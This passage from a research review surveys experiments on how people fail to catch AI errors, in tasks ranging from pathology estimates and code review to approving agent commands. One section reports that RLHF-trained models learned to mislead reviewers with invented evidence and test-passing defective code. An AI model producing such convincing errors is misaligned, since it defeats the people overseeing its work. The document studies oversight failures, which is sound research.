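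| Experiment | Task | The AI's mistake | What else the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Approve four social media posts for a clothing shop | Wrong opening hours in one post and wrong delivery terms in another | Nothing |
| 1B | Check a summary of customer feedback (all 160 participants worked in retail) | Praise for colour options that no customer had mentioned | Nothing |
| 2 | Approve an email for a car dealer | An online-only offer extended to the showroom | Nothing |
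| 3 | Process a refund | No mention of a missing charger | Complexity of the procedure, and workload |
| 4 | Schedule a doctor's appointments | No room for a break the doctor had asked for | Working independently or as part of a team |
| 5 | Settle a warranty claim on a television | Blaming the customer's power supply despite signs of a defect | Judging performance by procedure or by results |

In all six experiments, people who felt less accountable scored higher on complacency, which Le and Kunz define as intentionally neglecting to check an AI's output. In experiment 1A, each extra point of complacency raised the odds of accepting the two wrong posts, by about 75% for one and 60% for the other, but had no clear effect on acceptance of the two correct posts. This suggests that more complacent participants were worse at telling wrong posts from correct ones, as one would expect if they had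 not compared the posts with the information provided.

Le and Kunz assigned the instructions at random, but their main analyses compare people by how accountable they felt. This weakens the evidence that accountability itself reduces misses, because conscientious people may feel more accountable and also check more carefully, whatever their instructions.

In experiment 1A, the low-accountability instructions reduced felt accountability by 0.44 points. If they worked only through felt accountability and its effect on complacency, a rough calculation from the published coefficients suggests that they raised the odds of accepting the post with the wrong opening hours by about 8%. That would raise a miss rate of 50% to 52%. In experiment 2, the instructions changed felt accountability by 2.8 points, and the same calculation gives an increase from 50% to 57%.

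The last three experiments looked at circumstances that might make complacency more likely or more harmful. Feeling unaccountable was most strongly linked to complacency when the procedure was complex and the workload heavy. Complacent people were less willing to oversee the AI's output when they worked in a team, but not when they worked independently, which fits the model of free riding.

Complacency was also associated with a tendency to trust wrong output when performance depended on following procedures, but not when it depended on results. A reviewer whose manager counts completed checklists might fill them in without judging the output. However, these results are based on measures of willingness and trust rather than on the errors people missed, and participants in a role-play don't risk losing a customer or a job.

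Both sets of results could be true, because the bonus rewarded workers for being among the best overall, whereas a manager's questions would give people a reason to check each output. Partners who expected to be evaluated only as a team checked less, which supports this explanation.

### Right judgements that turn wrong

A reviewer may miss an AI's error by never noticing it, or by forming the right judgement and then abandoning it after seeing the AI's answer. The experiments by Beck, Goulas and Le, with their colleagues, cannot easily separate the two because participants saw the suggested answer from the start. Researchers need to know what each person thought beforehand to observe a change of mind.

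In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts, nearly all of them qualified pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later they assessed the same images again with a real AI system's estimates on the screen. The AI was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum needed for a type of DNA test. In 67 of the 560 assessments with AI, an expert's estimate moved across the 25% line to agree with the AI. The change corrected a mistake in 29 cases and turned a right judgement into a wrong one in 38. They therefore put the rate of automation bias at 7% (38 of 560). They note that earlier medical studies found rates between 6% and 11%.

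The 7% is a share of all 560 assessments, including many in which the AI was right and others in which the expert was already wrong, so it is not a miss rate. The share of the AI's errors that misled an expert who had been right would be higher, perhaps much higher.

The AI may not have caused all 38 reversals. Estimating tumour cells by eye is difficult, and some experts would have given a different answer two weeks later even without the AI. A group that repeated the task without AI would have shown how often this happens, but every expert saw the AI's output in the second round.

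The AI improved the estimates on average, even though the experts who switched sides were wrong more often than right. Without a time limit, the average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7. This can happen when many estimates move a little closer to the truth while a few cross an important threshold in the wrong direction. A hospital that measured only the average error would miss the patients affected by those wrong crossings.

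Rosbach and colleagues also measured how far the experts moved towards the AI's estimate. If an expert first says 40%, sees an AI estimate of 20% and settles on 30%, the expert has given the AI a weight of 0.5. In a regression across all the assessments, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.44 and the expert's first estimate 0.55.

People usually move about 30% of the way towards someone else's advice, according to research that Rosbach and colleagues cite, so the experts seem to have given the AI more weight than people give a human adviser. This agrees with the teachers' greater deference to harsh AI marks, but the comparison is across different tasks. A weight near 0.5 is not necessarily a bias, because averaging two independent estimates makes sense if they are equally good. The experts were wrong to keep moving towards the AI when its estimate was poor, although they moved less than when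 it was good.

### Errors that people never notice

In AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), researchers describe their nursing experiment at Ohio State University, which suggests that an AI's answer can also stop people from forming the right judgement. They asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to review ten past intensive care cases and rate their concern about each patient. Participants saw each patient's vital signs and test results. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw an AI's prediction of whether the patient would need emergency care, AI notes highlighting relevant data, both, or neither.

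The predictions ranged from very accurate to badly misleading. Participants did well if they were more concerned about emergency patients than about other patients. Compared with working without AI, they performed 53% to 67% better with the best predictions and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones.

A fall of more than 100% means that the difference in concern reversed. Suppose a nurse without AI gives emergency patients an average concern rating of 7 and other patients 4, a difference of 3. A fall of 120% would change the difference to −0.6, so the nurse would be slightly less worried about emergency patients than about the others.

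Participants without AI easily handled some of the cases that the AI got wrong, so lack of knowledge does not explain the collapse in performance. Follow-up analyses suggested that participants with AI did not reliably recognise wrong predictions. AI Frontiers reports that the researchers think the prediction changed how people thought about the patient, and that they do not attribute the collapse to a lack of effort or a conscious decision to leave the judgement to the AI.

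The screen showed the AI's prediction as a solid red bar, along with the AI's notes. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that these notes had little influence even when they did not support the prediction. As in the circuit board experiment, people did not always use the evidence they could see.

The Greek teachers also had all the evidence they needed to work out the fair mark, by counting the correct answers. A teacher who left a harsh 5 in place may not have counted them, or may have counted them and decided to trust the AI. The final mark would be the same either way. Goulas and colleagues interpret the effect of the label as reluctance to overrule an AI, but teachers could also have examined the work less closely when they thought an AI had marked it.

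A reviewer may know roughly how often an AI is wrong and still accept a particular wrong answer. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes a classification task in which people received biased advice from an AI. Among those who had no warning of possible errors, 82% later said they had noticed some. Those who noticed errors estimated on average that about a fifth of the advice was wrong. People who followed the biased advice more often also tended to find the AI more helpful.

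### Time pressure and experience

Rosbach and colleagues limited the experts to ten seconds per image for half the images. Right judgements turned wrong in 19 of the 280 assessments with the time limit and 19 of the 280 without it. In these cases, the final estimate was off by an average of 28 percentage points with the limit and 19 without it. The experts also moved further towards the AI's estimate under time pressure.

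There were so few reversals that a real increase of a third or even a half could have gone unnoticed. The radiologists who missed more at double speed were working without AI. In the pathology experiment, AI seemed to offset some of the harm from hurrying. The time limit raised the average error by 1.7 points without AI and by 0.5 points with it, though the difference between these increases was not statistically significant.

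Other experiments on time pressure also had conflicting results. Rosbach and colleagues cite one in which people relied more on automation when they had less time and another in which they relied on it less. A countdown also differs from a heavy workload, which lets reviewers choose which outputs to rush. In Le and Kunz's refund experiment, neither a heavy workload nor a complex procedure clearly increased complacency by itself.

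Beck and colleagues found almost no correlation between the time workers spent and their accuracy. After adjusting for workers' attitudes and other characteristics, they found that slower workers were more accurate and missed fewer errors but raised more false alarms. Some of these workers may have been more thorough, and others may have grown more doubtful the longer they looked.

The findings on expertise also seem to conflict. Pathology experts with more years of experience relied less on the AI, but only two of the 28 had worked for less than five years. Among the teachers, the AI label had the largest effect on those who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology. Some of these differences were uncertain, and years of teaching experience made no significant difference. The nursing experiment included too few licensed nurses for a useful comparison with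 students, and its researchers write that experience does not reliably predict who will recover from an AI's mistakes.

One likely reason is that the tasks required different abilities. The pathology experts needed skill to make a good estimate of their own to compare with the AI's. The teachers only had to count correct answers, so extra qualifications could do little to help them find the fair mark. In the emissions task, knowing the reporting rules would probably have helped more than years of experience checking figures.

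Confidence is also a poor guide to how independently someone has judged. The pathology experts rated their confidence at an average of 3.6 out of 5 with the AI and 3.3 without it. Those who were confident in their unaided estimates tended to rely on the AI less, while those who were confident with its help tended to rely on it more. A reviewer's confidence in an output they accept may therefore come partly from the AI they are checking.

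## Experiments on reviewing long answers, code and agents' actions

A reviewer of a program, a long answer or an agent's finished work has to decide what to compare and when to stop, whereas someone checking one figure against a table knows which comparison to make. The reviewer can check a great deal without examining the part that contains the error. In the effort model, the rate *k* at which a reviewer finds errors therefore depends on what they check. Repeating a test that cannot expose a particular error will not help the reviewer find it.

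### Correct code, silent defects and visible failures

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied 36 people supervising a coding agent. Most described themselves as intermediate Python programmers. In each of six tasks, they asked the agent to write one function, and its code went straight into their file. They could then read the code, edit it, run it on their own inputs or question the agent. Before submitting the function, they had to run hidden automated checks on it, and it had to pass. They were warned in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functionality.

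The researchers controlled the agent's initial code. In two tasks, the code was correct. In two others, it passed the checks but had a silent defect that broke one of the requirements. In the last two, it failed the checks, and a comment explained why. Participants did one task of each kind, saw the results for their three solutions, and then did three more tasks.

They fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round (27.8%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51.4%). Over both rounds, 61% of the silent defects remained in the code they handed over.

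The improvement remained statistically significant after adjusting for task difficulty, but practice may explain some of it. The results shown between rounds also gave participants a reason to be suspicious. One said that failing a task "made me think there might be a trap in the questions". Developers rarely see such results for code they have just accepted, so the first-round figure is probably the better guide to everyday work. Even that figure may be too favourable, because a third of the tasks contained a silent defect and people tend to miss more defects when defects are rarer (the prevalence effect). On the other hand, some participants said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher.

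### One defect, step by step

One task was to work out each member's total from a list of approved charges, refunds and cancelled charges. The defective code treated a refund like a cancelled charge and ignored it. For a member with an approved charge of $40 and a refund of $40, the code gives a total of $40 instead of zero.

A participant could easily test this function without finding the defect. The automated checks passed, and rerunning the example from the task description or asking the agent to check its work might not reveal it. Even a sensible test with an approved charge of $40 and a cancelled charge of $25 gives the right answer, $40. To expose the defect, the participant had to try a refund or read the code that handled refunds. They then had to realise that the result was wrong, correct the code and test it again.

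Nine of the 12 people who faced this defect fixed it. Only one in 12 fixed a defect in a function for merging overlapping classes in a timetable. That code used "less than or equal to" where it needed "less than", so it merged a class ending at 10:00 with one starting in the same room at 10:00. To see the problem, a reviewer had to think about one class starting exactly when another ends. The share of defects left in the code ranged from 25% to 92% depending on the task, so an overall miss rate for code review depends as much on the chosen defects as on the reviewers.

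Dissanayake and colleagues used participants' messages, tests and edits to trace what happened in each of the 71 tasks with a silent defect:

| How far the participant got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Made general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the relevant one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
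| Recognised the defect but failed to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 29 of the 43 failures, the participant never tested anything specific to the task's requirements. Yet participants did more than the required checks in 92% of the tasks, so a manager who asked only whether they had done extra checking would have been satisfied. Five people produced evidence of a defect without recognising it, much like the circuit board inspectors who uncovered a fault but didn't report it. Participants overlooked 55% of the silent defects, not counting the four failed repairs.

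Participants did extra checking equally often in both rounds, but the quality of their checks seemed to improve. They produced evidence of the defect in 57% of tasks, up from 42%, though this increase could be due to chance. They recognised the defect in 54% of tasks, up from 31%, a statistically significant increase.

Some participants left the choice of tests to the agent. One mostly copied the instructions and asked the agent to handle edge cases (unusual inputs such as the two touching classes). Another asked it to generate tests and then ran them. This can work if the person understands what the tests cover. But if the agent gets a requirement wrong in the code, it may make the same mistake in the tests, and passing them is then little evidence that the code is correct.

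Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. The less experienced programmers were no less confident in their solutions, so asking people how sure they were would not have identified those who needed help.

### Confidence, time and activity

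Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 (79%) of the 43 tasks where a silent defect remained. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect. Seeing their first-round results did not make their second-round confidence a better guide to whether they had fixed the defect.

Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful. These averaged 4.1 out of 5 when they fixed the defect and 3.5 when they did not. Sixteen people fixed only one of the two silent defects, and they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on that one. But people who generally gave themselves high ratings did not check more than those who gave low ones. A rating that is unusually low for a person may therefore be a reason for them to look again, but the ratings are a poor way to compare reviewers.

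Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not. The longer time includes repairing and retesting the code, so the difference does not show that five more minutes would have prevented the failures. People also did not find more defects in the tasks that took longest. The refund task had the highest success rate and the shortest average time, 6.1 minutes. Almost everyone failed the timetable task, which took 8.7 minutes on average.

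Successful participants spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Measures of mouse movement did not distinguish successful from unsuccessful participants, and neither eye movements nor heart rate did so reliably. A company that judged diligence by keyboard activity might therefore penalise its most careful reviewers.

### After a visible failure

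In interviews before the experiment, people said they checked an AI's work less when it performed well and more when it made mistakes. One stopped checking after deciding that the AI was doing a good job. Another started checking again after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

The experiment tested whether a visible failure makes people more careful with the next piece of code. On average it did not seem to, as participants fixed 38.9% of the silent defects that came before a visible failure in the same round and 40% of those that came after one. However, how soon the defect followed the failure seemed to matter. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after the failure, but only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came in between.

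Chun and Wolfe's model of when people stop searching would also predict less checking after a correct task. But it describes small adjustments, and a collapse in checking after a single correct task would be much more abrupt. If that collapse did occur, reviewers of a good agent would be careless nearly all the time, because its failures would usually be separated by correct work.

The evidence for such a collapse is thin. The 11 tasks came from only six people, and some tasks tended to come earlier in the sequence than others. The difference remained significant after adjustment for difficulty, but Dissanayake and colleagues call it suggestive. The published counts also differ slightly: 40% of 35 tasks is 14 fixed defects, but the two groups add up to 13. If the missing fix was among the 11 tasks, that group's rate would double to 18%.

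### When help repeats the AI's mistakes

An AI could help reviewers who struggle to decide what to check by suggesting possible answers or breaking the judgement into smaller questions. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested both kinds of help on 3,957 questions. Some were about an AI's behaviour, such as whether a message was deceptive, whether a household robot should carry out a task, or whether an agent's record of its work showed sabotage. Others were about facts or about which of two replies a user had preferred.

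The researchers collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online workers. Three people answered each question without help, three with suggested answers and three with the smaller questions. The most common answer in each group of three was taken as its answer. AI models answered the same questions alone, which showed where people could have corrected a model's mistake.

In the first kind of help, Claude Sonnet 4.6 offered up to three candidate answers, each with a short argument. The screen showed them in random order and hid the model's confidence, so that people would not simply choose the answer it rated highest. In the second, Gemini 3 Flash divided the question into subtasks. It filled in the answers it was confident about, which the person could edit, and left the others blank. It then divided the unresolved parts further or combined the answers into a response for the person to review.

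| | No help, then candidate answers (Sonnet) | No help, then subtasks (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all questions | 62.5% to 61.7% | 62.5% to 64.5% |
| Accuracy where the model was wrong | 36.7% to 20.6% | 36.2% to 21.8% |
| Change where the model was right | Up 7.3 points | Up 11.5 points |

Overall accuracy barely changed because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Accuracy fell by 16.1 points on the roughly 35% of questions that Sonnet got wrong, which lowered overall accuracy by 5.6 points. It rose by 7.3 points on the rest, which raised overall accuracy by 4.8 points. Of the roughly 350 questions per 1,000 that Sonnet got wrong, the groups answered about 127 correctly without help and about 71 with Sonnet's candidate answers.

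For a safety reviewer, those lost corrections can matter more than the average. On detailed plans that a household robot should have refused to carry out, the miss rate was 10.3% without help, 18.8% with candidate answers and 15.1% with subtasks. With help, people were better at accepting safe plans, so the help seems to have reduced false alarms but increased missed errors.

Offering alternatives did little to protect people from a wrong suggestion. In some cases, the candidate that Sonnet ranked highest was wrong but another on the list was right. In those cases, only 11% of people who chose from the list picked the right answer on questions about deception, and 16% did on questions about users' preferences. They could not see the ranking, so the arguments may have persuaded them, or the answers Sonnet ranked highest may also have seemed plausible to them.

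People often had little to add to the subtasks. On the questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, and 86.5% of sessions had no blanks. People could still edit its answers, but they were mostly reviewing the model's reasoning rather than contributing their own. In one comparison of two replies, even the question of which was better overall had a pre-filled answer.

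Filled-in answers can mislead people even when the model reaches the right final answer. One question asked for a Danish film director born 24 years after a certain musician and 60 years after a certain film producer. The answer was Nicolas Winding Refn, and Gemini's final verdict was correct, but the screen showed only its subtasks. The three people who had this help each started from a different filled-in fact, such as the birth year of one possible producer, and each arrived at a different wrong director. One of the three people without help found Refn. This is an extreme case, since Shi and colleagues chose it from a ranking of the largest effects.

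Subtasks can also omit what the review is meant to check. Shi and colleagues describe an earlier project in which dividing up conversations failed completely at detecting deception. The subtasks revealed what a conversation was about, but not whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. A person could answer each one correctly and still miss the deception, much as reviewers who divide up a report can miss an error that spans several parts.

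Shi and colleagues warn that these comparisons are "not identified causal effects". They recruited people for each kind of help in separate studies, and their records do not show random assignment, so the groups may have differed in skill or effort. But less careful people would probably have done worse on all the questions. The groups with help did worse where the model was wrong and better where it was right, as one would expect if people were following the AI.

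On one set of factual questions, accuracy was 26.3 points lower with candidate answers than without help. Part of the loss may have occurred because the models giving help could not search the web, while the models answering the factual questions by themselves could. People working without help may also have searched, but the researchers don't know how many did.

The project also shows that data handling can easily distort such a comparison. On the cultural questions, the software that read people's answers at first discarded 25.8% of the answers from the group without help, because people had typed them in unexpected formats. It discarded almost none from the group with subtasks, whose screen constrained what they could enter. This difference accounted for most of the apparent advantage of subtasks on those questions before the researchers corrected the problem.

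Mistakes people made independently correlated less with a model's mistakes (0.41) than Sonnet's and Gemini's mistakes did with each other (0.60). Someone who always knew whether to trust Sonnet or the unaided group would have been right on 78.0% of the questions, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. Automatic rules for making that choice, based mainly on confidence, achieved almost none of this gain. Across 260 set-ups, the best rule for each scored an average of 0.3 points below the better of the two sources it chose between.

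### Answers trained to win approval

Many AI systems learn partly from human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training pushes the first model towards answers that the second predicts people will rate highly. Shi and colleagues warn that weak human judgement can reward behaviour that only looks good.

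This could change the reviewer's task. For example, suppose an AI drafts four answers, each with a 50% chance of being wrong, and releases the one that would look least suspicious to a reviewer. The reviewer has a *d′* of 2 and a criterion halfway between the two suspicion curves.

| | One draft | Least suspicious of four drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Error prevalence | 50% | 13% |
| Miss rate | 16% | 66% |
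| Escaped errors as a share of all outputs | 8% | 8% |
| Residual error rate | 16% | 9% |

Selection makes the answers much better on average, but it mainly removes errors that the reviewer would have caught and leaves the ones that look right. RLHF has a similar effect, although it changes the model rather than choosing among finished drafts. Unlike the prevalence effect, this raises the miss rate even if the reviewer's criterion does not change.

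The best-known early experiment is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, by Wen and colleagues (2024). People had three to ten minutes to judge answers from models before and after RLHF. The tasks were answering questions about long passages and solving programming problems. RLHF made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The miss rate rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems.

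This is worse than the outcome in the calculation, where selection at least made errors less common. Nobody had asked the trained models to mislead anyone, but on the reading questions they supported wrong answers with invented or selectively chosen evidence. On the programming problems, they wrote partly wrong code that was harder to read and passed the tests people tried.

The time limits make the result less general, because people given an hour might have found many of the errors. RLHF also relies on an imperfect prediction of human approval, so faults in that prediction could explain part of the effect. Training on the verdicts of slower, better-informed reviewers would reward convincing mistakes less. Developers now also train models on tasks with automatic tests of correctness, so the size of the effect in 2024 is a poor estimate for current systems. If the tests are incomplete, a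 model trained to pass them could still learn to write code with defects they don't detect.

### Approving commands one at a time

An agent's command may be only a few words long, but its effect can depend on files and settings that the command does not show. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports results from a browser game in which players approved or blocked a coding agent's commands under time pressure. Across more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions, players missed about a third of the threats, but some kinds were much easier to spot than others.

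| Kind of threat | Example | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously destructive | Deleting everything on the computer | 11.7% |
| Lasting change to the system | Adding a hidden scheduled task | 23.8% |
| Sending out data or running untrusted code | Contacting an unknown server | 33.4% |
| Reaching beyond the task | Displaying stored passwords for a cloud account | 35.0% |

Players most often missed the command "npm run analyze", which 64.7% of them approved. It runs whatever script the project has stored under the name "analyze". In the game, that script sent a report to an outside server, and the agent's history showed this just above the approval prompt. Players missed this and two similar commands 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attacks that sent out data or ran untrusted code. As with the silent defects in code, many people seem to have seen something familiar and not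 checked further.

Players also blocked many harmless commands. For example, they blocked the deletion of a folder of temporary build files 45% of the time. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

The game is a poor guide to how often people miss threats at work. About 34% of its commands were threats, whereas real threats are rare. Players had been warned to expect threats, had chosen to play, and had no project of their own to protect. Some of the game's labels are also debatable. For example, it counted displaying a personal settings file as a threat, but this is harmless if the user keeps no passwords there. scalex.dev acknowledges the time pressure and the unrealistic number of threats, and presents the results mainly as a way to compare threats with one another.

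Threats were much rarer in an experiment by Anthropic, which paid 1,053 testers to do coding work in a test environment and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. They blocked the command 13.6% of the time. The rate fell from about 17% when the command came early in a session to about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts.

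Signal detection theory predicts a large gap in miss rates between the game and this experiment. If misses and false alarms are equally serious, the best reviewer with a *d′* of 2 misses 25% of threats when 34% of commands are dangerous, but 83% when 2% are, as calculated earlier. The similarity of the observed miss rates may be partly luck, because the two groups saw different commands and had different reasons to care. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose by approving everything. Those who saw the dangerous command late may also have differed from the others, for example by clicking through prompts faster. Anthropic published the results to support its decision to replace manual approval with an automatic check as the default.

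Users of Claude Code approve almost all of its permission requests, but Anthropic reports that they reject 39% of the plans it presents. A plan may get more attention because it comes before the work starts and covers many actions at once. Users can also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the higher rejection rate does not prove that they miss fewer errors in plans.

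## Estimates of missed errors in working review systems

In everyday work, unlike in an experiment, nobody knows which accepted outputs are wrong. To estimate how many are, an organisation has to supplement its ordinary review, for example by planting known errors, adding a second reviewer or auditing accepted outputs later.

### Mixing in known errors

Suppose a company adds 20 seeded errors to a batch of AI outputs. Its reviewers, who don't know which errors are seeded, find 15 of the 20 (75%) and 45 real errors. If they find real errors at the same rate, the 45 are 75% of the total, so the batch contained about 60 real errors and the reviewers missed about 15.

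Twenty seeds give only a rough estimate. Reviewers who find 15 of 20 could plausibly have a long-run catch rate anywhere from 51% to 91%, so between about 4 and 43 errors could remain. Adding more seeds narrows the range, but somebody has to write them and then remove the ones that reviewers accept.

Using more seeds does not help if they are easier to spot than the real errors. In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, workers caught 82% of the figures with muddled digits but only 31% of those that broke the printed rules. Suppose a company seeds muddled digits, while all the AI's real errors break rules. If reviewers find 45 real errors, the company will estimate that there were 55 and that 10 remain. In fact there were about 145, and about 100 remain. If the seeds are harder to spot than the real errors, the company will overestimate how many remain.

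Seeds also make errors more common, which tends to lower the miss rate during the test. In a system that is wrong 0.5% of the time, seeding another 2% of outputs makes errors five times as common. Evans and colleagues limited this problem in their mammogram study by spreading the extra scans over nine months.

### Comparing two independent reviews

Another method needs no invented errors. Two people review the same outputs without seeing each other's verdicts. Say the first finds 30 errors, the second finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 18 of the first reviewer's 30, or 60%. If that person also found 60% of all the errors, the 24 imply a total of

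30 × 24 / 18 = 40.

Together the reviewers found 36 different errors (30 + 24 − 18), so they both missed about 4. Chance variation alone could put the number missed anywhere from zero to about 10. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate how many fish live in a lake, by tagging one catch and counting the tagged fish in the next.

The formula assumes that a reviewer is equally likely to find an error whether or not the other reviewer found it. But reviewers usually miss many of the same errors. In the earlier example, two reviewers each miss 10% of the easy errors and 90% of the hard ones. If there are 50 errors of each kind, each reviewer finds 50, including about 41 that both find. Together they find 59 errors. The formula estimates a total of 61, which would leave 2 undiscovered, but 41 actually remain.

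A real test shows the same bias. Anthropic ran its automatic check on the 1,053 dangerous commands it had planted among testers' permission prompts. The testers blocked 143, the automatic check blocked 937, and both blocked 137. From these numbers, the formula gives an estimate of 978 dangerous commands in total, with 35 missed by both, but both actually missed 110. The testers blocked 15% of the commands that the automatic check caught but only 5% of those it missed, so commands that got past one were more likely to get past the other.

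The estimate also depends on correctly judging when two reviewers have found the same error. In the example with 40 errors, failing to recognise three of the 18 matches would raise the estimate to 48. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to search 565 draft medical notes that AI scribes had written from consultations. The models made twelve passes, most of which looked for a different kind of mistake, and 618 findings passed a strict check. Many described the same mistake as another finding. One way of grouping them gave about 265 distinct errors, and another gave between 352 and 529.

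False alarms also raise the estimate, because one reviewer's false alarms rarely appear on the other's list. If six of the first reviewer's 30 flags were false alarms, the estimate should have been 32 instead of 40. The method gives no usable estimate when reviewers have divided the outputs between them, because their lists cannot overlap.

### Auditing a sample of accepted outputs

An organisation can estimate the residual error rate directly by rechecking a random sample of the outputs its reviewers accepted. Suppose they accepted 9,000 outputs, and an auditor examines 400 of these and finds 6 that are wrong. The estimated residual error rate is 1.5%, or about 135 errors among the 9,000. Because the sample contains so few errors, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 50 to 290 errors.

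The miss rate also depends on how many errors the reviewers caught. If they caught 315, they missed about 135 of 450, or 30%, with a range of about 14% to 48%. If the auditor had found no errors in the sample of 400, the 9,000 outputs could still contain up to about 67 errors at 95% confidence.

These ranges assume that the auditor is always right. An auditor who overlooks a third of the errors would find 6 when the sample contained 9, and the true total would be about 200. False alarms can distort the estimate even more because most outputs are correct. An auditor who wrongly marks 1% of correct outputs as errors will report about 4 errors in a sample of 400 that contains none. If 4 of the 6 reported errors were false alarms, the true total would be about 45.

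Error rates estimated from expert review can be far too low. Epoch AI estimated an error rate of about 5% from second reviews of FrontierMath problems, but its later update addressed 42% of the problems. Some of the later corrections may have been for faults that the second reviewers considered too minor to count.

The threshold for counting something as an error can matter more than the auditor's skill. Fox and colleagues had an AI model recheck 1,295 possible errors in a fifth of the notes, using the same evidence each time. The model confirmed 9.3% when told to reject a possible error wherever it could defend doing so, and 79.0% when given a lenient standard for confirming errors. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the notes in this sample were counted as containing at least one error.

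Doctors' judgements did not settle which standard was right. A physician on the research team upheld 20 of 21 errors that had survived the strict check, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 in another sample. But both judged every rejected item they saw to be a real failure, so the strict count left out some real errors. The rejects may not all have been real errors, because the researchers had drawn these items from those that the models rated as important.

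By that strict count, 31.3% of the 565 notes contained at least one error. The notes were unedited drafts of recorded or scripted consultations, so this figure measures how common errors were before review, not how many errors doctors miss. Some notes of telephone calls described physical examinations that had not taken place. In one call, the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not, and the draft note described an examination of the rash.

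Fox and colleagues also cite a company's evaluation of its own product on 385 consultations. An automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the AI's notes, while clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2%. If the automated reviewer was always right, the clinicians passed about three-quarters of the faulty notes, but if the clinicians were always right, about three-quarters of the automated reviewer's flags were false alarms. The two percentages alone are not enough to tell which is closer to the truth.

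### What doctors leave in an AI's draft

When an organisation keeps both the AI's draft and the version that a person signed, auditors can find errors in the draft and see which ones survived. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial, posted on medRxiv in October 2026, that provides such a comparison. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children leaving a paediatric emergency department to have a discharge document that doctors either assembled from standard templates or edited from an AI model's draft. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of them with AI drafts.

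The drafts contained 22 additions that the child's record did not support. Doctors removed 18 of them, a miss rate of 18%. The AI had also expanded 22 abbreviations wrongly, and doctors corrected only 6, a miss rate of 73%. With so few errors, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 39% for the additions and from about 52% to 87% for the abbreviations, but these ranges do not overlap.

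An invented detail may stand out to a doctor who has just seen the child, but a wrong expansion replaces familiar shorthand with a plausible phrase. Yesil describes doctors skimming past the expansions for this reason. Some doctors may also have noticed a wrong expansion and left it because it seemed harmless. The researchers rated none of the discrepancies in the doctors' final records as seriously consequential. Families understood the AI-assisted documents about as well as the conventional ones.

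The trial used random assignment to compare two ways of producing documents, not to compare careful doctors with careless ones or common errors with rare ones, so it cannot explain why doctors missed the errors they did. It also took place in a single hospital department, and its counts leave out any errors the researchers overlooked.

Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts (83%), but 16 wrong expansions still got through. A hospital that tracked only edits could therefore overestimate how carefully doctors reviewed the drafts. Many edits have nothing to do with errors. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* describes clinicians turning paragraphs into bullet lists, moving details to other headings and cutting repetition, as well as changing names and doses.

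The trial's two counts leave out omissions, which can be harder to spot. In *CARE* (2026), three clinicians compared AI-written summaries with the original documents and marked important sentences that the summaries had left out. Without help from the software being tested, they found 50.4% of the omissions. The clinicians were working on benchmark tasks rather than their own patients' records, so they could not draw on memories of a consultation, but they knew they were looking for omissions.

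Human review can remove most errors of some kinds. *For the record*, a review of research on AI-written clinical notes, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. If both figures are shares of the same notes, about one in eight of the affected notes still had such an error after checking. Omissions are probably harder to catch because they seldom make a sentence read oddly, as misheard words often do.

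In simulations covered by the same review, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft. At that rate, a doctor with 20 consultations a day would spend an hour and a half editing drafts, and would have good reason to hurry.

### A scientist and a team of agents

A complete record of conversations allows another kind of count. Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, analysed three sessions in which one scientist directed a team of AI agents at an X-ray facility to map how tiny rods and particles arrange themselves in thin films. A lead agent passed the scientist's requests to four specialist agents, which ran the instrument, analysed the data, chose where to measure next and reported the results.

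After the sessions, an AI model searched the messages twice for corrections, meaning any point where someone showed that an earlier claim or action was wrong. Corrections found in both searches counted, and those found in only one needed support from two of three further checks. The model then traced who had introduced each error, who had first caught it and who had fixed it. The table shows who caught the specialist agents' errors.

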